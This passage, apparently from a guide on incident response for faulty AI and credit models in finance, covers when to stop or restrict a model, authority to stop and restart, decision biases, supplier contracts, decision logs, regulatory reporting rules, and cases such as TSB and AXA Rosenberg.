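The average diagnosis time is misleading if a few incidents take much longer than the rest. Suppose diagnosis takes 2 hours in four incidents out of five and 17 hours in the fifth, for an average of 5 hours. If the team has no diagnosis after 2 hours, it has 15 more hours to wait, rather than the 3 left until the average. If a fault costs $40,000 an hour and there is a 30% chance of one, running the model for those 15 hours costs $180,000 on average, compared with $36,000 for 3 hours. The remaining wait may grow with each hour that passes without a diagnosis, so the team should redo the estimate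 as the incident goes on.

### Restricting the model while staff check it

The team can also restrict the model during the check and stop it fully only if staff confirm a fault. Suppose a restriction costs $2,000 to set up and $2,000 an hour to keep in place, and the harm without it would be $400,000 an hour.

If the restriction removes nine-tenths of the harm, the average cost is $23,100, $8,000 less than stopping first. If it removes three-quarters, as the lender's $2,000 cap on loans might, the average cost is $32,100, slightly more than stopping first. So when the harm is this fast, a restriction has to remove more than three-quarters of it to be better than stopping first. At $40,000 an hour, even the weaker restriction costs about $18,600, a little less than the $20,100 for checking with no restriction.

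These comparisons assume the team knows how much harm the restriction prevents. The team can estimate this for a limit on loan size, but excluding one product or region could prevent all the harm or none of it.

### Customers' losses and the firm's costs

The formula adds customers' losses to the firm's costs as if one party paid both. In many incidents, customers bear the harm from the faulty model and the firm pays for the stop and the fallback. If the firm in the example counts only its own costs, running until diagnosis costs it nothing, checking while running costs $14,100 and stopping first costs $31,100. The firm would then leave the model running however large H became.

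Including customers' losses corrects this, but the firm still has to decide how much weight to give them, and no monitoring method can supply the right weight. A $40 loss may mean little to one customer and a missed meal to another. If the firm counts each dollar that customers lose as three, harm of $40,000 an hour becomes $120,000. That is above the $113,000 at which the team should stop first, so the same evidence now leads to a different choice.

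Promising full refunds would move some of the harm onto the firm and give it a reason to act sooner. It wouldn't help with losses that money can't repair, such as a lost home. The firm also can't weigh discrimination against the cost of the fallback, since the law may forbid discrimination however expensive the fallback is.

A stop may also inconvenience different people from those it protects. A half-hour pause at the lender makes about 240 sound applicants wait so that about 90 others don't receive loans approved by mistake. Most people would probably accept that, but they might disagree if the pause lasted two days, or if the 90 could comfortably afford their loans and only the lender risked a loss.

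## Who may stop the model, and how people misjudge the choice

Even when the estimate favours stopping at once, the model keeps running until someone with the authority stops it. A firm can give that authority to the person on duty, such as the analyst who receives the alert, or reserve it for senior managers. People who favour stopping before the cause is known usually want the analyst to be able to stop the model alone, while people worried about the cost of a stop want a manager to approve it.

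### The analyst on duty or a senior manager

The main argument for letting the analyst stop the model is speed. Duffus and May argue that when a committee shares the responsibility and no individual can act, the response tends to stall when speed matters most. They want the bank to name a person who can act before an incident occurs. *AI incident response plans*, guidance from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists who can make the "no-go" decision among the questions staff should be able to answer during an incident. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system.

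One reason to require a manager's approval is that the analyst may know little beyond the alert. A manager is more likely to know which services depend on the model, how many underwriters are free and what the bank has told its regulator. Requiring approval also prevents one careless or resentful employee from shutting down a service.

The lender can work out how long it is worth waiting for a manager's approval. Suppose the analyst would stop the model on every alarm, and the manager would refuse half of the unnecessary stops. As before, there is a 30% chance of a fault, a stop costs $20,000, the fallback costs $6,000 an hour and a check takes half an hour. The manager saves the lender about $8,050 per alarm on average. That saving justifies waiting up to 47 minutes for an answer if a faulty model does $40,000 of harm an hour, but only four minutes if it does $400,000 an hour.

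The manager may also wrongly refuse a necessary stop. If that happened with one necessary stop in ten, and the model then ran for the five hours until diagnosis, the longest worthwhile wait for approval at $40,000 an hour would fall to about 23 minutes. At $400,000 an hour, approval wouldn't be worthwhile however quickly the manager answered.

When harm builds more slowly, a sensible rule is that the analyst calls the manager and may stop the model alone if nobody answers within ten minutes. When harm is fast, the analyst shouldn't have to call first. The analyst's authority should also be limited to a specific action. At the lender, that would be holding all contracts. At a bank with a faulty fraud filter, it would be switching to the tested substitute. Letting every payment through or blocking them all would still need a manager's approval.

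### One person to stop, two to restart

Some firms may prefer to let one person stop a model but require two to approve restarting it. The argument is that applicants wait if the analyst wrongly holds the lender's contracts, whereas a faulty model that is wrongly restarted begins making bad loans again, and staff may have stopped watching because they think the incident is over.

There is also more time to think before a restart. In the earlier example with fast harm, restarting after a clean check risked about $35,000 an hour on average, while waiting half an hour for a second person's approval cost $3,000 in fallback. For a fraud filter whose fallback costs $40,000 an hour, the same wait costs $20,000, so the bank needs a second approver who can answer within minutes, even at night.

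The second approver helps only if they examine the evidence separately. If each of two people would miss a remaining fault 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. If the second person reads only the first one's summary, both would still miss it close to 20% of the time. At the lender, one person could review the replay while the other compares new files with the credit bureau's reports. IAPP advises firms to measure and document a repaired model's performance before returning it to full use. Both approvers can check those results.

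None of the regulations described earlier requires this arrangement. The EU's trading standard lets a single designated employee turn a system back on after it reaches its limit on repeated executions. Two approvals would also be a nuisance after an obvious mistake, such as an analyst stopping the wrong model. The firm could let the analyst undo a stop alone within, say, five minutes if no alarm is active on that model.

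### Why 72% of banks don't lack a kill switch

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) is the usual source for the claim that most banks can't stop their AI. In April 2026, the company asked 230 US banking professionals, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" and had them choose one of four answers. Reporting AI failures to regulators was chosen by 87 people (37.83%), kill-switch protocols by 79 (34.35%), and customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks by the other 64.

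Respondents had to choose an area even if their bank was well prepared in all four. Someone whose bank had tested a kill switch on every model could still have picked kill-switch protocols if the other three areas were in even better shape, and someone whose bank had no kill switch could have picked regulatory reporting. The answers therefore rank a bank's weaknesses and don't show how many banks lack a switch. The 72% combines the top two answers and counts people, several of whom may work at the same bank.

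The publisher, Wolters Kluwer, helped to spread the misreading. It reported in a press release that 34.35% of respondents had said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place" (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). American Banker wrote that more than a third of US bankers couldn't say with confidence that they had kill switches. Neither question was in the survey. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits if banks feel unprepared.

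The survey of 300 banks is more direct evidence, since 42% of them lacked defined kill switches for models that cross preset limits. Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk* reports a poll of more than 600 IT and business professionals in Europe by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors. In that poll, 59% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. The poll wasn't limited to banks, and respondents who didn't know may have colleagues who do.

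### When only the supplier has the switch

A bank usually has to answer to its regulator for a model it buys, but the supplier may be the only one able to turn it off. Duffus and May point out that naming someone inside the bank achieves little if the contract gives that person no power over the supplier. If the supplier's help desk takes four hours to respond at night and the fault causes $40,000 of harm an hour, the wait costs $160,000.

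The bank can often protect customers by acting on its own. A lender that buys only a score can stop using it and hold the contracts. The problem is more serious when the supplier also carries out the decision, as a collection agency does when it sends messages to borrowers.

Duffus and May recommend that contracts require the supplier to report incidents promptly, let the bank see the model and its data, pass on complaints that suggest a fault, and tell the bank when the model changes. Wolters Kluwer adds duties to monitor performance and report drift, along with audit rights. Most of these terms help a bank find out about a fault. To act on it, the bank would also need terms such as these:

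- The bank can suspend the model on its own instruction, without first proving a fault.
- The bank has its own switch, or the supplier must act within a stated number of minutes at any hour.
- The bank can restrict the model, for example with a cap on loan size, or return to an earlier version.
- The supplier keeps inputs, outputs and version records, and hands them over during an incident.
- The bank can test the switch and the fallback with live cases.
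- The bank owes no penalty or minimum-use fee for the time the model is suspended.
- The supplier can't restart the model without the bank's approval.

A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get all of these. In that case, it should prioritize the right to suspend and build its own queue to hold the supplier's decisions before they reach customers.

### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

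Even someone with clear authority to stop a model may decide badly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people tend to give up on a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own.

In their first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used real students' applications to predict how well those students had done, and could earn $1 for each of ten predictions that came close enough. Before these paid predictions, about half of them saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students and learned how those students had done. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own.

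In Collins's re-analysis of the data, *An example data analysis*, 116 of the 181 people who hadn't seen the model at work (64%) chose it, compared with 44 of the 180 who had (24%). The model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, while their own earned $1.38. Seeing their own mistakes didn't put people off their own predictions in the same way.

Dietvorst and colleagues had got weaker results in some similar studies, so they repeated one of their experiments with 1,036 people. Participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. According to the counts in *Reproducing the original findings*, 57% of those who hadn't seen the model at work chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The effect held up, but the gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 14. In another of their studies, people also turned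 away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions.

Later research supports the claim that people react badly to algorithms' errors, but not that they dislike algorithms in general. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which people lost trust in algorithms more quickly after errors, and notes that experts in a field are often more averse to algorithms than other people are. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found only a small average aversion to AI. They concluded that this aversion depends strongly on context and often results from how researchers study it.

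In an incident, this error makes people more inclined to stop the model and reluctant to restart it. An underwriter who finds two bad approvals may conclude that the model is broken, although a sound model also approves some people who later default. The lender can guard against this by counting the bad approvals in twenty files from an ordinary day and comparing the morning's count with that. However, the model in these experiments was working normally, and losing faith in a model that has developed a new fault may be correct.

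Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Staff may therefore accept a repaired model more readily if the lender tells them what went wrong and what has changed.

### Trusting a model for too long

People can also rely too much on automation, which is known as automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that usually warned them of important events. When the computer failed to warn them, these students missed more events than those without it.

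*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which reviews later research, describes people deferring to AI in consequential settings too, and concludes that resistance to AI advice is "neither universal nor stable". In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34% of bankers called automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated systems, the greatest human risk to their AI safety. More chose it than any other answer, although the survey measured opinion and not how often such deference happens.

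Automation bias makes staff more likely to leave the model running, mostly before anyone has noticed a fault. The same team can show both this bias and algorithm aversion in one morning. Staff who trust the monitor may overlook odd approvals for an hour, then see a few bad ones and want the model off for good. The random daily check of files would help with the first mistake, and a restart condition that the firm has agreed in advance would help with the second.

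### Preferring harm by omission

Many people consider it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing. Spranca, Minsk and Baron tested this in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a food that he knows the opponent is allergic to, or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Many participants thought the recommendation was more immoral, though the player's aim was the same in both versions. Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated the findings in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020).

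These participants judged imaginary people, so the experiments don't show how often a response team makes the same error. But the error would probably favour leaving the model on. If the analyst stops a sound model, she makes about 480 borrowers an hour wait, whereas the harm from leaving a faulty one running seems to come from the model.

A firm can reverse the effect of this tendency by setting an expiry time on permission to run a doubtful model, so that the model stops unless someone renews the permission.

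### Judging the decision by its outcome

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked students to rate decisions made under uncertainty, such as a doctor's decision to carry out a risky heart operation. The students knew the risks the doctor had known, but rated the decision more highly if the patient survived than if he died. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer and colleagues repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with a larger group and found the effect again.

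The outcome shouldn't change the rating, because the doctor couldn't have known it. The same is true of the analyst. When there is a 30% chance of a fault and a faulty model would do $400,000 of harm an hour, stopping first is the right choice, even though seven stops in ten will turn out to have been unnecessary. A manager who judges each stop by its result will criticise the analyst for those seven, and the analyst will soon start to wait before stopping a model.

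After a disaster like Knight's, this error may lead staff to stop models too readily for a while. In ordinary times it probably discourages stops, because people can see the queue a stop caused but not the harm it prevented. A decision log written at the time helps, since a reviewer can see what the analyst knew.

### The fine for TSB's former technology chief

Personal liability might make people stop a faulty model sooner, to avoid having to explain to a regulator why they left it running. It might also make them wait for a lawyer or a committee to share the blame. In the best-known British case, the bank TSB, which then had about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform in April 2018. The move disrupted online, telephone and branch banking and affected 1.9 million customers. TSB took until December to resolve all the problems.

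In its *Final Notice* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the move, £116,600, or 15% of his annual income. He paid £81,620 because he settled early. The PRA found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main IT supplier, SABIS, a company in the same group. It made no finding that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly, or been dishonest.

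Abarca had relied on a letter in which SABIS said it was confident that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter were expectations rather than facts about completed work. The letter also drew on assurances from subcontractors, most of which came with caveats. Abarca still told the board in a single paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation, and he didn't include the letter in the board's papers.

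The PRA fined Abarca over preparations for a launch, not for failing to stop a running system, so the case is more relevant to restarting a model than to stopping one. A manager who restarts a model because the supplier has written that it expects the fault to be fixed would make much the same mistake. The two approvers should ask which tests the supplier has finished and repeat at least one themselves.

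How the case would affect someone deciding whether to stop a model is less clear. The PRA judged Abarca on the steps he took beforehand, which is fair to someone who made a reasonable choice and was unlucky. But it opened the investigation because of the disruption, and took into account how long it lasted and how many customers it affected when setting the fine. A manager could conclude that it is safest to avoid any visible outage, including one caused by stopping a faulty model.

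Theory doesn't settle whether liability makes people stop a faulty model sooner, and no experiment or case described here measures this. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) models workers who can follow an algorithm's forecast or override it. Less skilled workers would do better to follow it, but they sometimes override it to look skilled. Concern for reputation could therefore cause unnecessary stops as well as delays.

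Liability seems most likely to help if it covers preparation. A senior manager can reasonably answer for whether the switch works, whether staff have tested the fallback and whether someone with authority is on duty at 3 a.m. The analyst who uses the switch needs protection, so the lender could promise in writing that nobody will be disciplined for a stop made in good faith under the agreed triggers, even if the model turns out to have been sound.

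## Recording a decision made before the cause is known

Reviewers tend to judge a decision to stop a system by how it turned out, so a decision log helps only if staff write it while they are still uncertain.

### What goes into an entry

Each entry starts with the time, so that a reviewer can tell what staff could have seen by then. It then gives each fact with a source that someone else can check. For example, "165 of 300 applications passed between 9:00 and 9:15, according to the monitor" is much more useful to a reviewer than "Approvals are very high."

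Guesses about the cause go on a separate line, each with a rough probability. If the analyst writes at 9:15 that the new release broke the model, colleagues may be repeating it as fact by 9:45 instead of looking at the data. The entry should also list what nobody knows yet.

The log then lists the options the team considered and the estimated cost of each. The estimates can be rough if the reviewer can see how the team reached them. A log that lists only the chosen option doesn't show whether the team considered a milder one.

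The entry ends with the choice, the name of the person who made it, the finding that would reverse it and the time of the next review. The finding should be specific enough to hold someone to, such as "We'll restart if twenty files match the credit bureau's reports" rather than "We'll restart if things improve."

A decision to leave the model running needs the same entry. Otherwise staff have to justify a stop in writing but not a decision to carry on, which gives them another reason not to stop. Suppose the lender sends money only at 5 p.m., and until then staff can cancel a mistaken approval for about $15. The analyst could write at 9:15 that the model stays on until 9:45, that a fault would cost about $2,700 an hour, and that she has locked the payment program until someone checks the morning's approvals. She could add that two wrong files in twenty would change her mind. If the model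 turns out to be faulty, her entry will show that waiting was still reasonable.

### Four entries from one morning

In this sample, the lender sends money within minutes of approval, so each mistaken loan costs it $2,400 on average. A software release went live at 8:55 and approvals jumped at 9:00.

| | 9:15 | 9:45 | 10:30 | 11:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and sources | 165 of 300 applications passed since 9:00, against a normal 120 (monitor). The release changed several programs (change log). | Last month's applications get the same scores and decisions as before (replay). 6 of 20 approved files lack debts that appear in the bureau's reports (staff check). | The bureau's original messages contain the missing debts (saved copies). The old import program, back since 10:20, reads them correctly (test). | 50 new files in a row match the bureau's reports (staff check). 41% of about 2,600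 held applications pass on rescoring (monitor). |
| Guesses | The release is the cause (70%). | The new import program drops debts (80%). | No other data is wrong (80%). | The fault is gone (97%). |
| Unknowns | Whether the model, its data or the applicants changed | Whether the bureau or the lender lost the debts | Whether the new program damaged other data | Why the new program dropped the debts |
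| Options and estimated costs | Run during a half-hour check: $151,000. Hold contracts: $38,000. | Resume: $432,000 an hour. Keep holding: up to $67,000 an hour. | Resume: $86,000 an hour. Human review: up to $67,000 an hour. | Resume fully: $13,000 an hour. Resume at half volume: $6,500 an hour, plus a short wait for some applicants. |
| Choice | Hold all contracts | Keep holding, save the evidence, then restore the old import program | The model proposes and staff confirm each loan | The model decides 600 applications an hour |
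| Made by | D. Shah, duty analyst | L. Moreau, credit manager | L. Moreau | L. Moreau and T. Reed, model risk |
| Would reverse it | The replay and 20 files show nothing wrong | The bureau's messages also lack the debts | Any new file with wrong data | One wrong file, or a pass rate above 50% for 15 minutes |
| Next review | 9:45 | 10:30 | 11:30 | 12:00 |

The costs are averages that allow for the chance of a fault. The two figures at 9:15 leave out the later cost of the fallback, which is the same for both options. The figures at 10:30 and 11:30 are based on the assumption that any remaining fault would do as much harm as the first.

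The first guess was partly right. The release caused the jump, but through the program that imports the bureau's data, not through the model. If the 9:15 entry had stated as fact that the model was broken, the team might have restored last week's model, and the debts would still have been missing.

At 11:30 the lender restarts the model without knowing why the new program dropped the debts. Restarting is defensible because the old program works, and the entry leaves the cause as a question someone still has to answer. Shah and Moreau skip the $2,000 cap in their plan because staff have already explained the jump.

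Nobody should edit an earlier entry. If Shah later finds that 163 applications passed, not 165, she adds a new entry with the correction and the time she made it. Software that timestamps each entry and blocks changes makes this easy to enforce.

### What to save before changing anything

The sample team could tell who had lost the debts only because it kept the bureau's original messages. If it had saved only the data that reached the model, it would have had six files without debts and no way to tell who had lost them.

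Before it changes anything, a team should save:

- the model's version, and the versions of the programs around it
- the inputs, both as the supplier sent them and as the model received them
- the scores, the decisions and their times
- the thresholds, fixed rules, overlays and other settings
- the alerts, the monitoring data and the change log

Settings are easy to forget. With a saved list of them, Knight Capital's staff might have remembered the flag before they restored the old code. For an AI agent, the team also needs a record of the instructions the agent received, the documents it looked up and the actions it took.

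Saving all this can delay containment. If copying takes ten minutes and there is a 70% chance of a fault that costs $432,000 an hour, the delay costs about $50,000 on average. The lender avoids most of that cost by holding the contracts first, which leaves the model and its data unchanged. A broker can likewise disconnect a router from the market but leave it on, because switching it off might clear its memory.

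Some containment steps destroy evidence. A rollback may overwrite files, and a restart may delete the queue staff wanted to examine. If harm is growing by the second, the team should contain it anyway and record what the step may have erased. At Equifax, which produced about 1,100 wrong scores an hour, spending ten minutes copying evidence first would have affected around 180 more people. That delay seems justified if it allowed staff to find and correct all the other wrong scores.

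Saving the evidence continuously is better, because then nobody has to copy it during an incident. Microsoft advises firms to decide before an incident how to balance customers' privacy against the need for such records. A lender could store the bureau's messages for 90 days, restrict who can read them, and suspend deletion when an alarm goes off.

### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

EU law restricts changes that could hide the cause of a serious incident. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report the incident, investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Paragraph 6 requires the provider to inform the competent authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

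The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, so a message at 9:50 would probably be enough before a rollback at 10:20. The paragraph also concerns investigations that follow a report, so, read literally, it wouldn't prevent anyone from disconnecting a model in the first hour.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies the restriction more broadly, to any change that could harm the authorities' assessment. Its examples include software updates, configuration changes, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. On that reading, a rollback or a new threshold requires telling the authorities first. Holding contracts in a queue probably doesn't, because it leaves the model unchanged.

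A lender that built its own model is the provider. A lender that bought its model must tell the supplier about a serious incident "immediately", which under the draft means within 24 hours. If the supplier doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the lender takes on the provider's duties under the draft.

Many financial firms have a narrower duty because paragraph 9 requires providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The draft treats the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, as equivalent. In the draft's example, a financial firm would still report a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. A bank that made 180 bad loans an hour would probably have nothing to report under Article 73. A software company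 that sells credit scores but has no reporting duty under DORA may not qualify for the narrower duty.

The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. It is two days for a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice by one firm in three EU countries at once. The first report can be incomplete.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the amended timetable in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone it. The timetable does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which for lending models start on 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas notes. Lenders therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until then. Even after that date, the Act applies to a system already in use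 only if its design changes significantly, so a lender that keeps its 2026 model largely unchanged could stay outside Article 73 for years.

### Reporting an incident with an unknown cause

Financial firms also have to report incidents under rules that apply whether or not AI is involved. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) provides the template for DORA's initial notification, intermediate report and final report. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) explains British rules that start on 18 March 2027. In the US, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule in 2021 that gives banks 36 hours to notify their regulator.

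| | EU (DORA) | UK (from 18 March 2027) | US (36-hour rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 24 hours of deciding that it meets a threshold; payment firms have 4 hours from detection | Within 36 hours of determining that it qualifies |
| Updates | Within 72 hours of the first report | After each significant change | None required |
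| Final report | Within a month of the latest intermediate report | Within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 in exceptional cases | None required |
| If the cause is unknown | The root cause can wait for the final report | The firm can give the origin as "Unknown" | The notice doesn't have to include a cause |

The British updates and final report apply to an "enhanced" group that includes banks, building societies and payment firms. Other firms submit one short report. The FCA says a firm may need up to 60 days, for example when an incident is so complex that nobody immediately knows the root cause. An EU firm that can't meet a deadline must tell its regulator before the deadline passes and explain why.

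All three sets of rules cover incidents other than cyberattacks. The FCA's examples include a failed upgrade and an analyst who uploads the wrong payment file. The EU template has categories for system and process failures, and the US agencies' examples include a failed upgrade that causes widespread outages.

It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that runs normally but makes bad decisions. The British definition includes events that affect the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of customers' data, and the EU and US definitions use similar ideas. If an import program omits people's debts, the event probably meets the definition because it damages the integrity of the data. If a model predicts badly because the economy has changed, the event probably doesn't, since the data is correct and the software works.

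The incident must also be serious enough to count as major, which generally means that it affects critical services and crosses at least two of DORA's thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists these thresholds, which include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration and more than €100,000 in financial impact. The lender's 45 mistaken loans from 9:00 to 9:15 would cost about $108,000, which is close to the financial threshold, but the lender won't know the true figure until borrowers default or repay.

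In the UK, a firm must report an incident that risks intolerable harm to consumers or puts at risk the soundness of the firm, other firms, or the stability of the market. Fifteen minutes of bad loans would almost certainly not meet any of these thresholds. If the firm contains an incident before it reaches a threshold, it doesn't have to file this report, though it may still have to tell the FCA under its general duty of openness. Stopping a system can also cause a reportable incident. If a bank turns off its fraud model and card payments fail as a result, the outage counts even if the model was sound.

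Gomez and colleagues also point out that DORA requires firms to group incidents that share a root cause. A team that doesn't know the cause of two small incidents can't tell whether to group them, so its log should note possible links.

Deadlines start at different moments, such as when a firm detects an incident, becomes aware of it or decides that it qualifies, so the log should record each of these separately. Otherwise a firm could delay its deadline by not deciding whether the incident qualifies, and nobody could tell afterwards.

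### AXA Rosenberg's hidden delay

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a model that chose shares largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, and another used those estimates to build portfolios. The SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) found that a new version introduced in April 2007 contained a coding error. Some risks arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the program failed to convert them to the same scale, so a risk of 5% might arrive as 0.05 and count for a hundredth of what it should. The model therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as heavy exposure to one industry.

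An employee found the error in June 2009 and proposed fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told staff to keep quiet about the error and leave it in place until a new version of the risk component was ready.

Waiting for the new version had some justification, because a rushed change to software that ran more than a thousand portfolios could have introduced another error. A defensible entry in June 2009 might have recorded that the fix needed two weeks of testing, that managers would meanwhile manually limit each portfolio's exposure to any one industry, and that the chief investment officer had agreed and would tell clients.

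Rosenberg told staff not to inform the chief investment officer. The firm made only "rudimentary and limited analyses" of the error's effect. Its policy required staff to tell senior management about any control failure that could cost $100,000. The error cost clients about $217 million over roughly 30 months, or around $240,000 a day, so even a poor estimate would have exceeded that threshold.

The firm fixed the error for its American portfolios in September and for the rest by early November. Some members of the committee that approved the change didn't know that it corrected an error. Clients had been complaining that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries, and the firm blamed market volatility. In October, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model. The chief executive learned of the error in late November. The SEC learned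 of it in late March 2010, after announcing an inspection, and clients were told in April.

The SEC (2011) links the whole $217 million to the late disclosure in its press release, but attributes the losses to the error itself in its order. If the losses built up evenly, only about a tenth to a seventh came after June 2009. The concealment still did harm, because if they had known about the error, clients could have moved their money and managers could have reduced the exposure. The firm and its affiliates repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither he nor the firm admitted or denied the findings.

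A log wouldn't have stopped Rosenberg if he had controlled who could read it. Each entry should therefore go automatically to someone outside the team, such as a compliance officer. The SEC's settlement required the firm to maintain an anonymous channel for employees to report breaches.

### The case against detailed logs

Responders object that they don't have time to write an entry. If the fault in the lender's system costs $7,200 a minute, spending three minutes on an entry before stopping the system costs $21,600. The FCA accepts that responding and reporting at the same time is difficult, so it reduced the information it asks for in the first report.

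Staff can stop the model first and write the entry straight afterwards. The first entry can be two sentences dictated by the analyst, and a colleague who isn't working on the fault can fill in the rest. The log also saves some work later, because the British report covers the time of detection, the actions taken and the actions planned.

The more serious objection is legal, because regulators and claimants may obtain the log. An entry with "customers could lose $40,000 an hour" beside "leave running" would look very bad in court, even if the choice was sensible. Staff who fear this may write entries too vague to be useful.

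Incidents leave records even when a firm keeps no decision log. At AXA Rosenberg, the employee who found the error described it in an email and proposed an immediate fix. That left evidence of what the firm knew, but the SEC's order mentions no record of a good reason for waiting. With a decision log, a firm at least has its reasons on record alongside the damaging facts.

Some firms have their lawyers run the investigation to keep its documents confidential. In the US, legal privilege generally protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. AXA Rosenberg's settlement barred it from using privilege to withhold its compliance consultant's reports from the SEC. A firm can reasonably keep legal advice in a separate document and record facts and decisions in the log.

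Despite these replies, a log does create exposure for a firm that knowingly lets a harmful model run, and customers are better off for it. The case for logs rests on reasoning and a few disasters, since none of the evidence described here compares the decisions of firms that keep logs with those of firms that don't.

A lender that logs every unnecessary stop as well as every real fault can replace its guesses about false alarms and the cost of stopping with its own figures. Gomez and colleagues note that international banking rules treat near misses as useful data for managing risk, and that aviation rules require blame-free investigations of them. Analysts should be more willing to record unnecessary stops honestly if the lender promises not to discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith.

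### Evidence for a restart

The most convincing test uses the saved inputs that exposed the fault. If the messages that lost their debt data at 9:05 now pass through the live system intact, the team has repaired or bypassed at least that fault. Microsoft recommends testing a fix under varied conditions, so the lender should also test applicants with no debts, applicants with many, and joint applicants.

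The fifty clean files in the sample log are strong evidence against the original fault. If it still affected three files in ten, the chance of fifty clean files in a row would be about 1 in 56 million. They are much weaker evidence against a rarer fault, because a check of fifty files would miss a fault that affected one file in a hundred about 61% of the time. Staff would need to check around 300 files to have a 95% chance of catching that fault, which would take five hours at 60 files an hour. Software that compares every bureau message with what the model received could do the same check in minutes.

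Generative models need repeated tests even on the same input. If an agent gives a harmful answer once in 20 attempts, a single test will miss it 95% of the time, and it takes 59 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The restart entry should include the evidence for restarting, any remaining unknowns, and who will resolve them by when. If nobody finds the cause, the lender can restart with a control that would catch a repeat, such as an alarm on the share of applicants with no recorded debts. It should then record in the log that the cause was not found and that it restarted with this control, and not describe the fault as fixed.

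### Correcting the decisions already made

The lender should use the correct data to rescore the 300 people who applied between 9:00 and 9:15, because repairing the import program doesn't correct decisions already made. It should then list everyone whose decision changes. In the sample, that is about 45 borrowers who received loans they probably can't afford.

The borrowers did nothing wrong, and the lender may have no right to demand the money back. It could let them return unspent money without charge, or offer smaller payments over a longer period. If the fault had instead caused the system to refuse creditworthy applicants, the lender would need to contact them the same day.

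AXA Rosenberg's repayment shows how to correct losses that build up over time. An independent economics firm estimated how much extra risk each portfolio carried every month and how that affected its return. It then assumed that the client would have reinvested the missing money. If the error cost a $10 million portfolio 0.1% in the first month, the client lost $10,000. If the portfolio would have returned 2% in the second month without the error, that loss grew to $10,200 before the second month's own loss, so a refund of only $10,000 would have left the client short.

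The SEC found losses in 608 of 1,421 portfolios. It made the firm account for each payment, including its amount and date, whether it was returned, and the firm's efforts to find clients it couldn't reach. The lender could keep a similar list of each applicant's original decision, corrected decision and remedy, with the date the applicant received the remedy. An entry such as "all affected customers contacted" wouldn't show who never replied.

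The lender also has to correct its own records. It should mark the 45 loans so that nobody uses their faulty inputs to train the next model. Otherwise that model will learn from 45 heavy borrowers whose files show no debts.
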